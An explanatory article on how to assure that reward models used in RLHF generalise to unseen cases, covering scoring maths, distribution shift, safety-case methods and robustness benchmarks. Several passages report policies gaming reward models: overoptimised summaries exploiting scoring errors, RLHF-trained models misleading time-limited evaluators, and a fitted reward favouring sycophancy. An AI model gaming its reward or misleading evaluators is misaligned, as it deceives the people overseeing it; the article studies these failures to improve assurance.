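# Assurance standards for how reward models generalise to unseen cases

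## What a reward model is and what generalising correctly means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good a response to a prompt is. It is used in place of human judgement where asking people would be too slow or expensive, either during a language model's training or when a finished system picks one of several answers. The language model that produces the responses is called the policy. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in turning a raw language model into a chat assistant.

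Developers fit a reward model to a limited set of judged examples and then use it on cases outside that set. Generalisation is the question of whether its scores stay right on those cases. Someone who has to vouch for the answer needs assurance, meaning justified confidence based on stated evidence, and there is no agreed standard yet for how much evidence is enough. The difficulty comes partly from how the model produces its scores and partly from the word "right", since a score can be right in one sense and wrong in another.

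### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons rather than scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired people to read a Reddit post and two summaries of it and pick the better summary. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries and added a small linear layer that turns its internal representation of the post and summary into a single number. They then trained the model so that it tended to give the larger number to the summary people picked.

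"Tended to" needs a precise rule, and the common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden strength $r(x,y)$, and that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

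Dividing the numerator and denominator of the first form by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second. Suppose the reward model scores two responses 2.0 and 0.9. The gap is 1.1, $e^{-1.1}$ is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is about 0.75, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first response about 75% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Training minimises the average surprise at what the labellers actually chose. Write $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one; over $N$ comparisons the loss is

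$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

In the example, the loss is 0.29 if the labeller picked the first response and 1.39 if the labeller picked the second. A model that scored the two equally would have a loss of 0.69 either way. A confident mistake therefore raises the loss more than a confident success lowers it. If three in four labellers prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores predicts a 75% chance of that choice. The size of the gap is supposed to indicate how contested the choice is.

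The loss leaves something else open. Add 10 to both scores and they become 12.0 and 10.9, with the gap still 1.1. More generally, replace $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is any number that depends on the prompt alone. Then

$$\big(r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

and no prediction changes. Developers choose a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero; Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did the same with the responses of the policy they started from. But each of those shifts is one constant for the whole model, and the freedom is one constant per prompt. A score of 3 for an answer about tax law and 1 for a poem do not show that the tax answer is the better piece of work. (They may be some evidence of it,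 since one network computes both scores, but nothing in the loss enforces this.) The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and not by reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Calibration here means agreement between the stated probabilities and how often they come true.

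The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, that only differences in that number matter, and that pairs are independent, with no effect of who did the labelling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and states that real preferences often violate them. When labellers disagree, for example, the reward model has to merge their views into one ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) recounts a result about linear rewards, which score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Even an optimally fitted linear reward can rank response b above response a when every labeller preferred a.

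### The main kinds

The model described so far is a scalar scorer: one number for a whole response, read off a layer added to a language model.

Process reward models score a chain of reasoning at the end of each step. They need labels for the steps, typically correct, neutral or incorrect, whereas outcome reward models learn only from whether the final answer was right. Scoring each step helps to locate errors, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes step-level signals as noisier and easier to exploit with wordy, empty steps.

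*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a generative reward model as one that writes a critique, a rubric or a check of the solution before giving a verdict. The written reasoning does not guarantee a sound verdict. Reinforcement learning for these models commonly rewards only the verdict, so a careful critique and a muddled one receive the same reward if they reach the same conclusion. Sources disagree on whether such models generalise better. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that they hold up better on unfamiliar data, while the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that they score below other reward models on standard tests. On the leaderboard in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a scalar model came first with 84.1 points, slightly ahead of language models acting as judges,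 which came second and third with 82.1 and 80.5.

Finally, a policy's own probabilities imply a score. The idea comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), whose subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the trained policy gives to a response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ the probability under the reference policy, the model as it was before training. The implicit score is

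$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

with $\beta$ a fixed positive number. A response scores well if training has made it more likely.

Scalar and implicit reward models can behave differently on new cases even when their training data and loss are the same. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both types this way from the same six language models. When they paraphrased or translated the test responses, the implicit models did worse than the scalar ones. On new subject matter (mathematics and code), the implicit models did as well or better. The researchers' explanation is that implicit scores depend more on the particular words in a response, so raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of another with the same meaning. Which design is safer can therefore depend on how the new cases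 differ from the training data.

### What people use the score for

The simplest use of a reward model is filtering, in which developers score candidate training examples and keep those that score well. The scores have no common zero point, so a single cut-off for all prompts relies on comparisons between prompts that the model was never trained to make. Keeping the best few responses to each prompt avoids this problem.

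Best-of-n selection draws n responses to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It does not change the policy's weights. Only the ranking within the prompt matters, so adding the same constant to all n scores does not change which response is kept.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy over many rounds so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score for drifting from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one type of output and to keep its outputs from differing too much from those the reward model saw in training.

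The standard measure of drift is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). In words: draw responses from the new policy, work out for each how many times likelier it is under the new policy than under the reference policy, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average. In symbols,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

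The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and the new policy always gives the same one of them, the ratio is 2 every time and the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

Best-of-n drifts too, because keeping only the highest-scoring response changes the distribution of responses. Many papers give its divergence as exactly $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. In the two-answer example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats for any n. The formula is close to the true value when every individual response is very improbable and n is not too large, which is often the case for long texts but not for short answers.

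With the penalty included, reinforcement learning maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and the ideal solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r$ gives the implicit score from the previous section, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly for later optimisation. That is exactly true for best-of-n, but the formula shows that under a KL penalty the sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well. The same scoring error can be harmless in one training run and ruinous in another, depending on $\beta$. If a response scores 1.1 points too high, its weight relative to the others triples when $\beta$ is 1 and grows about 60,000-fold when $\beta$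 is 0.1.

KL divergence is a limited measure of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increases it far more than best-of-n does, and they advise against using it to compare amounts of optimisation across the two methods. KL divergence also doesn't capture the direction of a change, and they point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding few nats of KL divergence.

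### Four ways a case can be unseen

Distribution shift means any difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. For reward models, the term covers four rather different situations.

New prompts are the most familiar kind of unseen case. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons, and labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%. The model transferred about as well as could be expected, but because labellers agreed only two times in three, the test could hardly have exposed a subtle fault.

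A reward model can misjudge new kinds of response even when the prompts are ordinary. The same team asked labellers to improve summaries by making small edits. The reward model ranked the improved version first 82.8% of the time, against 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model ranked the improved version first only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. The model had learned a bias towards longer summaries, which showed only where the longer summary was not the better one. Razin and colleagues' paraphrases and translations are also new kinds of response.

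Responses produced by optimising against the score are not random samples. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both search for high-scoring responses, and they find ones that the reward model overrates as well as ones that are good. The search can find an error region (the set of prompt and response pairs that the reward model scores seriously wrongly) even if the region is so small that random testing never reaches it. OpenAI's account of its summarisation project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, gives an example. In a Reddit post, a 28-year-old asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. A policy optimised too hard against the reward model begins its summary with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continues into an obscene plea for a change of policy. An ordinary sample of summaries would not have included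 anything like it. This stage, in which the score keeps rising while a trusted measure of quality (the gold reward) falls, is called overoptimisation.

The fourth kind of unseen case is a task too hard for the labellers to judge. A developer can test the reward model on the other three kinds by collecting labels for the new cases. On these tasks, though, the new labels may be wrong in the same way as the old ones. OpenAI raised this possibility early on, giving the example of questions whose answers would take people a lot of research to verify.

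All four occur together in real use. A policy trained on difficult programming problems gets prompts that nobody labelled and answers them in a style the reward model has not seen. Training also pushes the policy towards answers that score well, and it may produce code that a hurried reviewer cannot assess.

### Correct by what measure?

The basic statistic in this field is preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model ranks the better response first, with ties usually counting half. What it measures depends on who or what decides which response is better.

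Correctness is most often judged against the labellers' choices, which are cheap to collect and are what the model learned from. But these choices are noisy. In the Reddit project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If a reward model reaches 75% accuracy on data like these, that figure alone doesn't show whether the remaining 25% comes from faults in the model or disagreement among people.

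A more demanding target is considered judgement, meaning what the same people would choose with more time, better information and a chance to reflect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 participants choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected response as the one the participant had chosen. In 91% of those trials, the participant did not object. One participant had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one, errors included, for its "specific and accurate" information. This makes it hard to treat a single click as evidence of a settled preference, although it does not show that the original choices were bad, and some participants who noticed the swap may have kept quiet. Bad labels also may not show up in preference accuracy, the usual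 statistic, which fell by less than one percentage point when Wu flipped 10% of the training labels at random.

Developers can also measure a reward model against a written specification. Anthropic publishes a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) split it into 329 items that a language model could score separately. They then fitted weights for 89 of these items to rankings made by AI judges guided by the constitution. The fitted reward still favoured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which the constitution discourages, and the researchers had to correct the weight themselves. So judgements guided by a specification can depart from it. Sycophancy also cannot be identified from a response alone, because agreement with a user may be flattery or an honest opinion. Gaebler and colleagues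 therefore compared the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. A reward model that is given only one prompt and one response cannot make that comparison, however well it generalises.

Checkable answers are the clearest target where they exist. Malik and colleagues include instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which a short program can verify. But such checks cover only part of what makes an answer good, since code can pass every test and still be unreadable. Ranking right answers above wrong ones is also not enough. A policy asked to name a colour of the rainbow has seven good answers, and a reward model that strongly favours "red" over "green" is making a mistake even if it scores both above every wrong answer. The benchmark therefore also checks whether the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the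 right ones.

These targets can differ, as with a program that works on small inputs but fails on very large integers. A labeller with ten minutes tries two small inputs, sees the expected output and approves. A reward model fitted to such approvals gives the program a high score, which is correct if the target is the labellers' choices. Given an afternoon, the same labeller would have tried a large integer and rejected the program. The program would also fail a full set of tests and violate a specification requiring it to handle every input the problem allows.

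*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a very similar experiment. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, while the full check used about 34. The researchers lacked enough human ratings to train a reward model for code, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This rule correlated with human ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two humans. Actual correctness correlated with human ratings at only 0.49, so the rule predicted those ratings better than correctness did. After reinforcement learning with this rule, human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, correctness barely changed, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

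The result was similar for reading comprehension, where the team did use a learned reward model, trained on votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. Approval rose by 9.4 points, again with hardly any gain in correctness. The policies were small by current standards, and how a fault in the reward model carries over into the policy is a separate question. Evaluators with more time would surely have caught more errors, but tight time limits are normal in labelling work, and on a test set labelled under the same ten-minute limit, the two-test rule would have appeared nearly as reliable as another human evaluator.

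## Stating the claim that the evidence must support

Choosing a target settles what counts as a right score, but nobody can test the bare statement "the reward model generalises". Every reward model scores some unfamiliar cases well and others badly. A supporter can point to the successes and a critic to the failures without the two disagreeing about a single fact. The statement becomes testable once it fixes five things:

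1. The use, meaning what the score decides (for example, which of several drafts a customer receives).
2. The range of cases: which prompts, in which languages, and which policy writes the responses.
3. The amount of optimisation, such as the n in best-of-n or a limit on KL divergence for a named training method.
4. The error allowed: how wrong a score must be before it counts, and how often that may happen.
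5. The consequence of an error, including whether anyone can put it right.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard definitions from safety engineering: a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. We therefore can't judge whether an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is high or low without knowing what harm the errors could cause.

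Engineers who accredit simulators already ask whether a simulator is faithful enough for a declared use, and they give no credit for realism beyond that. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) applies this principle to learned simulators that test control policies, and concludes that such a simulator must be accurate for the actions that the policy under test selects. Likewise, a reward model must be accurate on the responses that its policy produces.

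### From a system's hazards to a component's requirements

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out a well-known method for assuring learned components. Developers have since applied it in healthcare, cars and aerospace. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment.

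Developers first describe the whole system, its surroundings and the harm an error could do, then work out what the component must achieve. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use a car's stop-sign detector as their example. They start with the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, judged against a careful and competent human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will meet and how many camera frames will show each one. From this they derive the requirement that the detector must find any stop sign within 80 metres, in the right place, in 95% of frames. Braking for a sign that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision, so they also limit false detections to under 1% of frames.

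When a reward model is used for best-of-n, a claim about errors per draft is very different from a claim about errors per reply sent. Every extra draft is another chance for a bad one to get a score it doesn't deserve. Suppose the model overrates 1 draft in 100 by enough to rank it first. If these errors are independent, the chance that a set of 16 drafts contains at least one is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%. Extra frames have the opposite effect for a car's sign detector, which can miss one frame in twenty because the car gets many looks at each sign and later software can combine them.

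At the requirements stage, developers turn these demands into measurable properties of the model and list the conditions under which they must hold. For the stop signs, the conditions include four levels each of rain and fog, several angles of glare, and signs that are damaged or half hidden. The data must be relevant to the setting, accurate, balanced and complete. Paterson and colleagues imagine a team that has images from Germany and must remove the signs that do not occur on British roads. Accuracy also covers the labels, which for a reward model are human judgements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after the researchers replaced three specialists' majority vote with labels the specialists had settled by adjudication.

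Verification uses data that the developers never see. They have their own development data and internal test data, while a separate team collects realistic cases that might break the model. These cases stay hidden because developers who know about a particular failure can add it to the training set and fix that one example without fixing the wider class of failures.

Finally, the developers record their assumptions about deployment, monitor whether those assumptions still hold, and plan for when they do not. For example, if a pedestrian detector is fit only for daylight, the car measures the light and returns control to the driver at dusk.

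Paterson and colleagues say that they are mainly concerned with components such as image classifiers, not large language models. Reward models also learn from labelled examples, so the data and verification stages carry over fairly directly. But a policy in training does something close to adapting its outputs to exploit the reward model's mistakes, whereas stop signs don't change in response to an image classifier's mistakes.

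*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. These systems have no fixed data set to hold back for testing, so an independent team writes a verification plan before training starts and keeps it from the developers. In the paper's example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The vehicle reached its goal in 60.8% of 500 trials with random layouts. The verification team also ran 250 trials that started close to an obstacle, in which the vehicle reached its goal 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.5 time steps in unsafe zones.

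Both success rates are close enough to 60% for chance to matter. The unsafe-zone result is more instructive. It averaged 15.5 steps in the random trials, which Imrie and colleagues count as meeting the requirement. But the requirement sets a limit for the vehicle's missions, and the average could be 15.5 even if many missions were well above 20. The same mistake is easy to make with reward models, because preference accuracy is also an average and the errors that matter most may be rare.

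### Claim, argument and evidence

The AMLAS stages produce material for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its claim is the statement that someone wants to rely on, its evidence consists of test results and records, and its argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. The diagram also shows the assumptions and context that must hold for the case to be valid.

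People tend to leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues found an AI safety case in which evidence sat directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. The equivalent for a reward model would be "safe for training, because it scores 84 on a public benchmark". To make that an argument, someone would have to explain why the benchmark's responses resemble those the policy will write during training, and most readers would then notice the gap. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They want the case to start with development and continue through the system's life, although people dispute how demanding safety cases for AI should be.

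Even a sound safety case leaves some doubt, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats as normal. A case is more useful if it records where the doubt lies.

### When the reward is itself a hazard

Unlike most measuring instruments in engineering, the reward in reinforcement learning shapes the system it measures, so a badly chosen reward can cause harm even if the training works perfectly.

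Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, sketch a safety argument whose top-level claim is that a reinforcement learning system is acceptably safe in its environment. To support it, a developer would have to show that the system is safe as currently configured, that it stays safe when learning changes its behaviour, and that it can otherwise move safely into a fail-safe state. They give no evidence for these supporting claims. They also point out that the choice of rewards and costs is a safety decision, because a liberal choice may greatly increase the risk and an overprotective one may remove the benefit of using the system.

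*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The system's original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. The team defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, and added a penalty of 30 for each. After retraining, the system recommended a hazardous decision at 18,929 of 984,269 points in the patient records, compared with 20,079 before retraining and 21,489 for the doctors in those records.

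Changing the reward removed only about 6% of the hazardous recommendations, and the analysis covers only the hazards that the team had thought of. The definitions are also open to argument, since doctors have no agreed threshold for low blood pressure. With a learned reward model, a hazard missing from the labellers' comparisons is harder to spot because there is no written reward to check.

### Three claims about one assistant

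In this example, a gas and electricity supplier has an AI assistant that answers customers' messages. The supplier wants to use its one reward model for three jobs. The figures below are invented, but a real claim would need figures of the same kind.

The first job is to pick the best of 16 drafts.

> When a customer asks a billing question in English, the current version of the assistant writes 16 drafts and sends the one that the reward model scores highest. Nobody has trained this version against the reward model. Among questions for which at least one draft is correct, the assistant sends a draft that misstates a price, a payment date or a right to a refund for at most 1 in 1,000. Such a mistake costs the customer up to £200, which staff can repay.

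The condition that a correct draft exists keeps the claim about the reward model. If all 16 drafts are wrong, the fault lies with the assistant. The evidence needed is:

- several thousand real billing questions, collected after the developers finished the reward model, with 16 drafts for each from the current assistant;
- a check of every winning draft by staff who can see the customer's account, and of the other drafts whenever the winner is wrong;
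- separate results for question types that an independent team expects to be hard, such as a change of tariff in the middle of a month.

Five wrong replies in a random sample of 1,000 such questions would be enough to reject the claim. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1 in 200 samples of that size would contain five or more wrong replies.

The supplier also wants to train the assistant with the same reward model.

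> Developers train the assistant by reinforcement learning on billing questions and complaints, and stop before the KL divergence from the reference policy reaches 10 nats. Experienced staff rate each saved version's replies at least as highly, on average, as those of the reference policy. The share of replies that promise a refund the supplier does not owe rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points. A fault learned in training would affect every customer who raised the subject until the supplier withdrew the model.

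The results for the 16 drafts give little support here, because they come from a policy that had not yet adapted to the reward model. This claim needs:

- several training runs that use the planned method and prompts but different random seeds;
- staff ratings of replies from saved versions along the way, including some close to 10 nats, with enough time for each rating to catch a plausible falsehood;
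- a search for phrases, promises and habits that have become more common since training began.

A single run would refute the claim if, below 10 nats, the reward model's score kept rising while the staff ratings clearly fell below those of the reference policy.

Blocking dangerous answers is a different task again, even though the model and the customers are the same.

> The reward model scores each reply before it goes out, and any reply below a fixed cut-off goes to a member of staff instead. Some replies could kill someone by leading to a gas explosion, an electric shock or carbon monoxide poisoning. At most 1 in 1,000 of these reaches the user, even when the user is trying to provoke such a reply. At most 2% of harmless replies go to staff. The assistant has one attempt per message, and nobody has trained it against this score.

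Ordinary traffic contains very few dangerous replies, so a random sample of it says almost nothing about how many of them get through. The fixed cut-off is a further difficulty, since scores for different prompts have no common zero point. The limit of one attempt matters too. If the assistant could keep rewriting a blocked reply, 20 independent dangerous attempts would raise the chance of one getting through from 0.1% to about 2%. The supplier would need:

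- a large set of dangerous replies to many different prompts, some written by gas and electrical engineers and some by people hired to get past the filter;
- harmless replies on the same subjects, such as correct instructions for turning off the gas;
- results at the exact cut-off in use, and a test of what happens when no member of staff is free.

A repeatable way to get a dangerous reply past the filter would refute the claim, however many other dangerous replies the filter caught. For example, asking in a certain way might always let through a cheerful reply telling customers to air the kitchen and relight the boiler.

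### Claims that go wrong before testing starts

Some claims, such as "the reward model is robust", are faulty whatever the test results because they don't specify a range of cases. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models under ten kinds of change, five to the prompt and five to the style of the response. One model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, showed statistically significant effects under seven of them. Another, Llama3-8B-IDRM, showed such effects under only two, neither of which was among the seven. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the changes the user expects.

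No evidence can disprove the claim that a reward model is "accurate on cases similar to its training data" if its developers respond to every mistake by deciding that the case was not similar. They have to define similarity before they look at the scores.

In a subtler version, developers choose the test range after seeing the results. Suppose a reward model's true accuracy is 90% on each of ten question types, and the developers test it on 100 comparisons of each type. Chance alone will spread the results by a few points. If the developers then keep the five types with the best results and call them the intended range, they can expect to report about 92%, although the model's true accuracy on those types is still 90%.

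Narrowing the range of cases the claim covers is often the right response to a bad result, and AMLAS expects teams to revise earlier stages. But the narrower claim needs fresh test data, and the system has to enforce the restriction. If the reward model fails on complaints, the supplier can drop complaints from the claim only if the system sends them somewhere else.

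## Testing on shifted cases and searching for errors

Fresh test cases from the same source as the training data mostly measure how well a reward model has learned that source. To learn how it handles other cases, testers can change the cases in a planned way and measure the effect, or search for cases that it scores wrongly. Planned changes give an error rate, but only for changes that somebody thought of. A search can find errors that nobody expected, but doesn't show how common they are.

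### Building a shifted test set

Suppose the gas and electricity supplier wants its assistant to start answering customers who write in Polish. Testing the reward model on this shift takes five steps.

1. Name the shift exactly. A professional's translations of the ordinary billing questions are one shift. The questions that Polish-speaking customers really send are another, because those customers may also ask about different things.
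2. Hold everything else fixed. Translate the same questions and the same pairs of replies, so that each Polish comparison has an English twin.
3. Confirm the labels. A translator who drops a "not" can turn the better reply into the worse one, so people who read Polish should choose the better reply again, without seeing the reward model's scores.
4. Check for overlap with the training data. Look for copies, near-copies and cases from the same source, among the replies as well as the questions. If the supplier downloaded the reward model and its makers keep the training data secret, the safest course is to write new cases.
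5. Report each shift separately, and give the worst result as much prominence as the average.

The twins in the second step make the test far more informative. Say the reward model ranks 360 of 400 English pairs correctly and 340 of their Polish twins. If 22 pairs went from right to wrong and 2 went the other way, the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 55 went from right to wrong and 35 the other way, the evidence of a real loss is much weaker, but the model ranks 90 pairs differently even though their meaning stayed the same. That is a fault in itself, and it can't be seen from the two accuracy figures.

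Checking labels can greatly shrink a test set. For the chat part of one benchmark described below, researchers started with 519 prompts and kept fewer than 200 after asking people to confirm that the answers were correctly labelled as right or wrong.

This grid of invented figures illustrates the reason for the fifth step. Each cell gives preference accuracy on 200 comparisons. In the last column, the worse reply is always the longer one.

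| Customer's question | Assistant's usual replies | Same replies, reworded | Worse reply is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary billing question | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| Complaint | 92% | 91% | 88% |
| Change of tariff in mid-month | 91% | 89% | 48% |

The average is 86%, so the reward model would pass if the supplier had required an average of 85%. Accuracy stays at or above 91% when only the questions change (the first column) and at or above 90% when only the replies change (the first row). The model fails only when both change together, where its accuracy is slightly below chance.

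Weighting the cells by today's traffic would hide the problem even more. If that combination makes up 1% of comparisons, its failure lowers the weighted average by less than half a percentage point. But if the supplier trains the assistant against this score, replies may well grow longer, and the combination would then no longer be rare.

The lowest of nine results is partly due to bad luck. If the true accuracy were 90% in every cell, the lowest result would still be about 87% on average. A slightly low result therefore calls for a second test on new cases, but bad luck can't explain a result of 48%. A grid of ten kinds of question and ten kinds of reply, with 200 comparisons per cell, needs 20,000 comparisons, so testers have to choose which cells to test. The best candidates are the cells where an error would do most harm and those towards which training is likely to push the policy.

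### Style, wording and what the user asked for

Many tests of reward models pair a strong language model's response with a weak one's, so a reward model can do well simply by favouring the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) removed most of this clue by having GPT-4o write both responses. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and kept one right and one wrong. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert a factual error into a correct answer. In one pair, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says entanglement. A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

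They then produced each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of these, the right answer is more elaborate in another three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the last three. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average of nearly 40 reward models, scored 74.7% on the first group, 89.0% on the second and 46.6% on the third. A reader who saw only its average of 70.1% could not tell that it was below chance on a third of the comparisons. In the third group, its accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

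Thirteen of the top 20 models fell below 50% on that last group. One model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, showed the reverse pattern, scoring 69.4% when the wrong answer was more elaborate and 57.5% when the right one was. It seems to favour short, plain answers. It would have ranked as the most robust of the 20 on a test that checked only for a bias towards longer answers.

The separation of style from substance is imperfect. GPT-4o made the short versions by summarising the long ones, and a summary of a faulty proof may leave out the fault. In the safety part, most of the wrong responses are harmful answers from a different, uncensored model, so differences between the models' writing can again give away the wrong response. This may be one reason the same Skywork model reached 95.7% there.

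Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether reward models' rankings survive changes that shouldn't affect them. They started from RewardBench, a public test on which leading reward models scored 95% or more, and applied 28 kinds of change. Some were templates, such as putting quotation marks around the text. Others imitated ordinary noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases, and text converted to speech and back. A third group was specific to code, mathematics or safety. Because quotation marks could justifiably lower a response's score for style, the researchers usually changed both responses and checked only whether the same one still ranked first.

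In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, so part of the original score had come from the formatting. The scalar reward model that did best on the original test also lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes, so the original ranking was a poor guide to which model to choose.

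These figures contain some label noise because a language model wrote the paraphrases and the researchers checked the meaning of only a small number by hand. The template changes are less prone to this noise, and they also caused large falls.

Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy. They trained a reward model on human scores $s$ with a second term that penalises any difference between the score of a response $y$ and the score of its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$:

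$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2 .$$

With $\alpha$ set to 10, the average fall in accuracy on difficult chat questions shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, even though most of the changes in the test were nothing like paraphrases. But a smaller fall can accompany lower accuracy. On safety questions, the fall shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but accuracy on the changed cases dropped from 75.3% to 73.1% because the new model had started from a lower level. A model that scored every response the same would have no fall at all. Testers should therefore report accuracy before and after the change, as well as the difference.

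Researchers now use the benchmark to compare training methods, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does. This is sensible, but developers who pick a method because it does well on these 28 changes need to test it on other changes.

Bigger reward models are not reliably steadier. When *Reward Auditor* tested three sizes of the InternLM2 reward model, the 1.8-billion-parameter version showed statistically significant effects under four of the ten changes, the 7-billion version under seven and the 20-billion version under six.

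Some changes of style *should* alter the ranking, because the user asked for them. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 items. For each item, language models wrote four responses to one prompt, varying the formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt for each response, intended to make that response the only suitable one. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community workshop. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, making 12 prompts per item.

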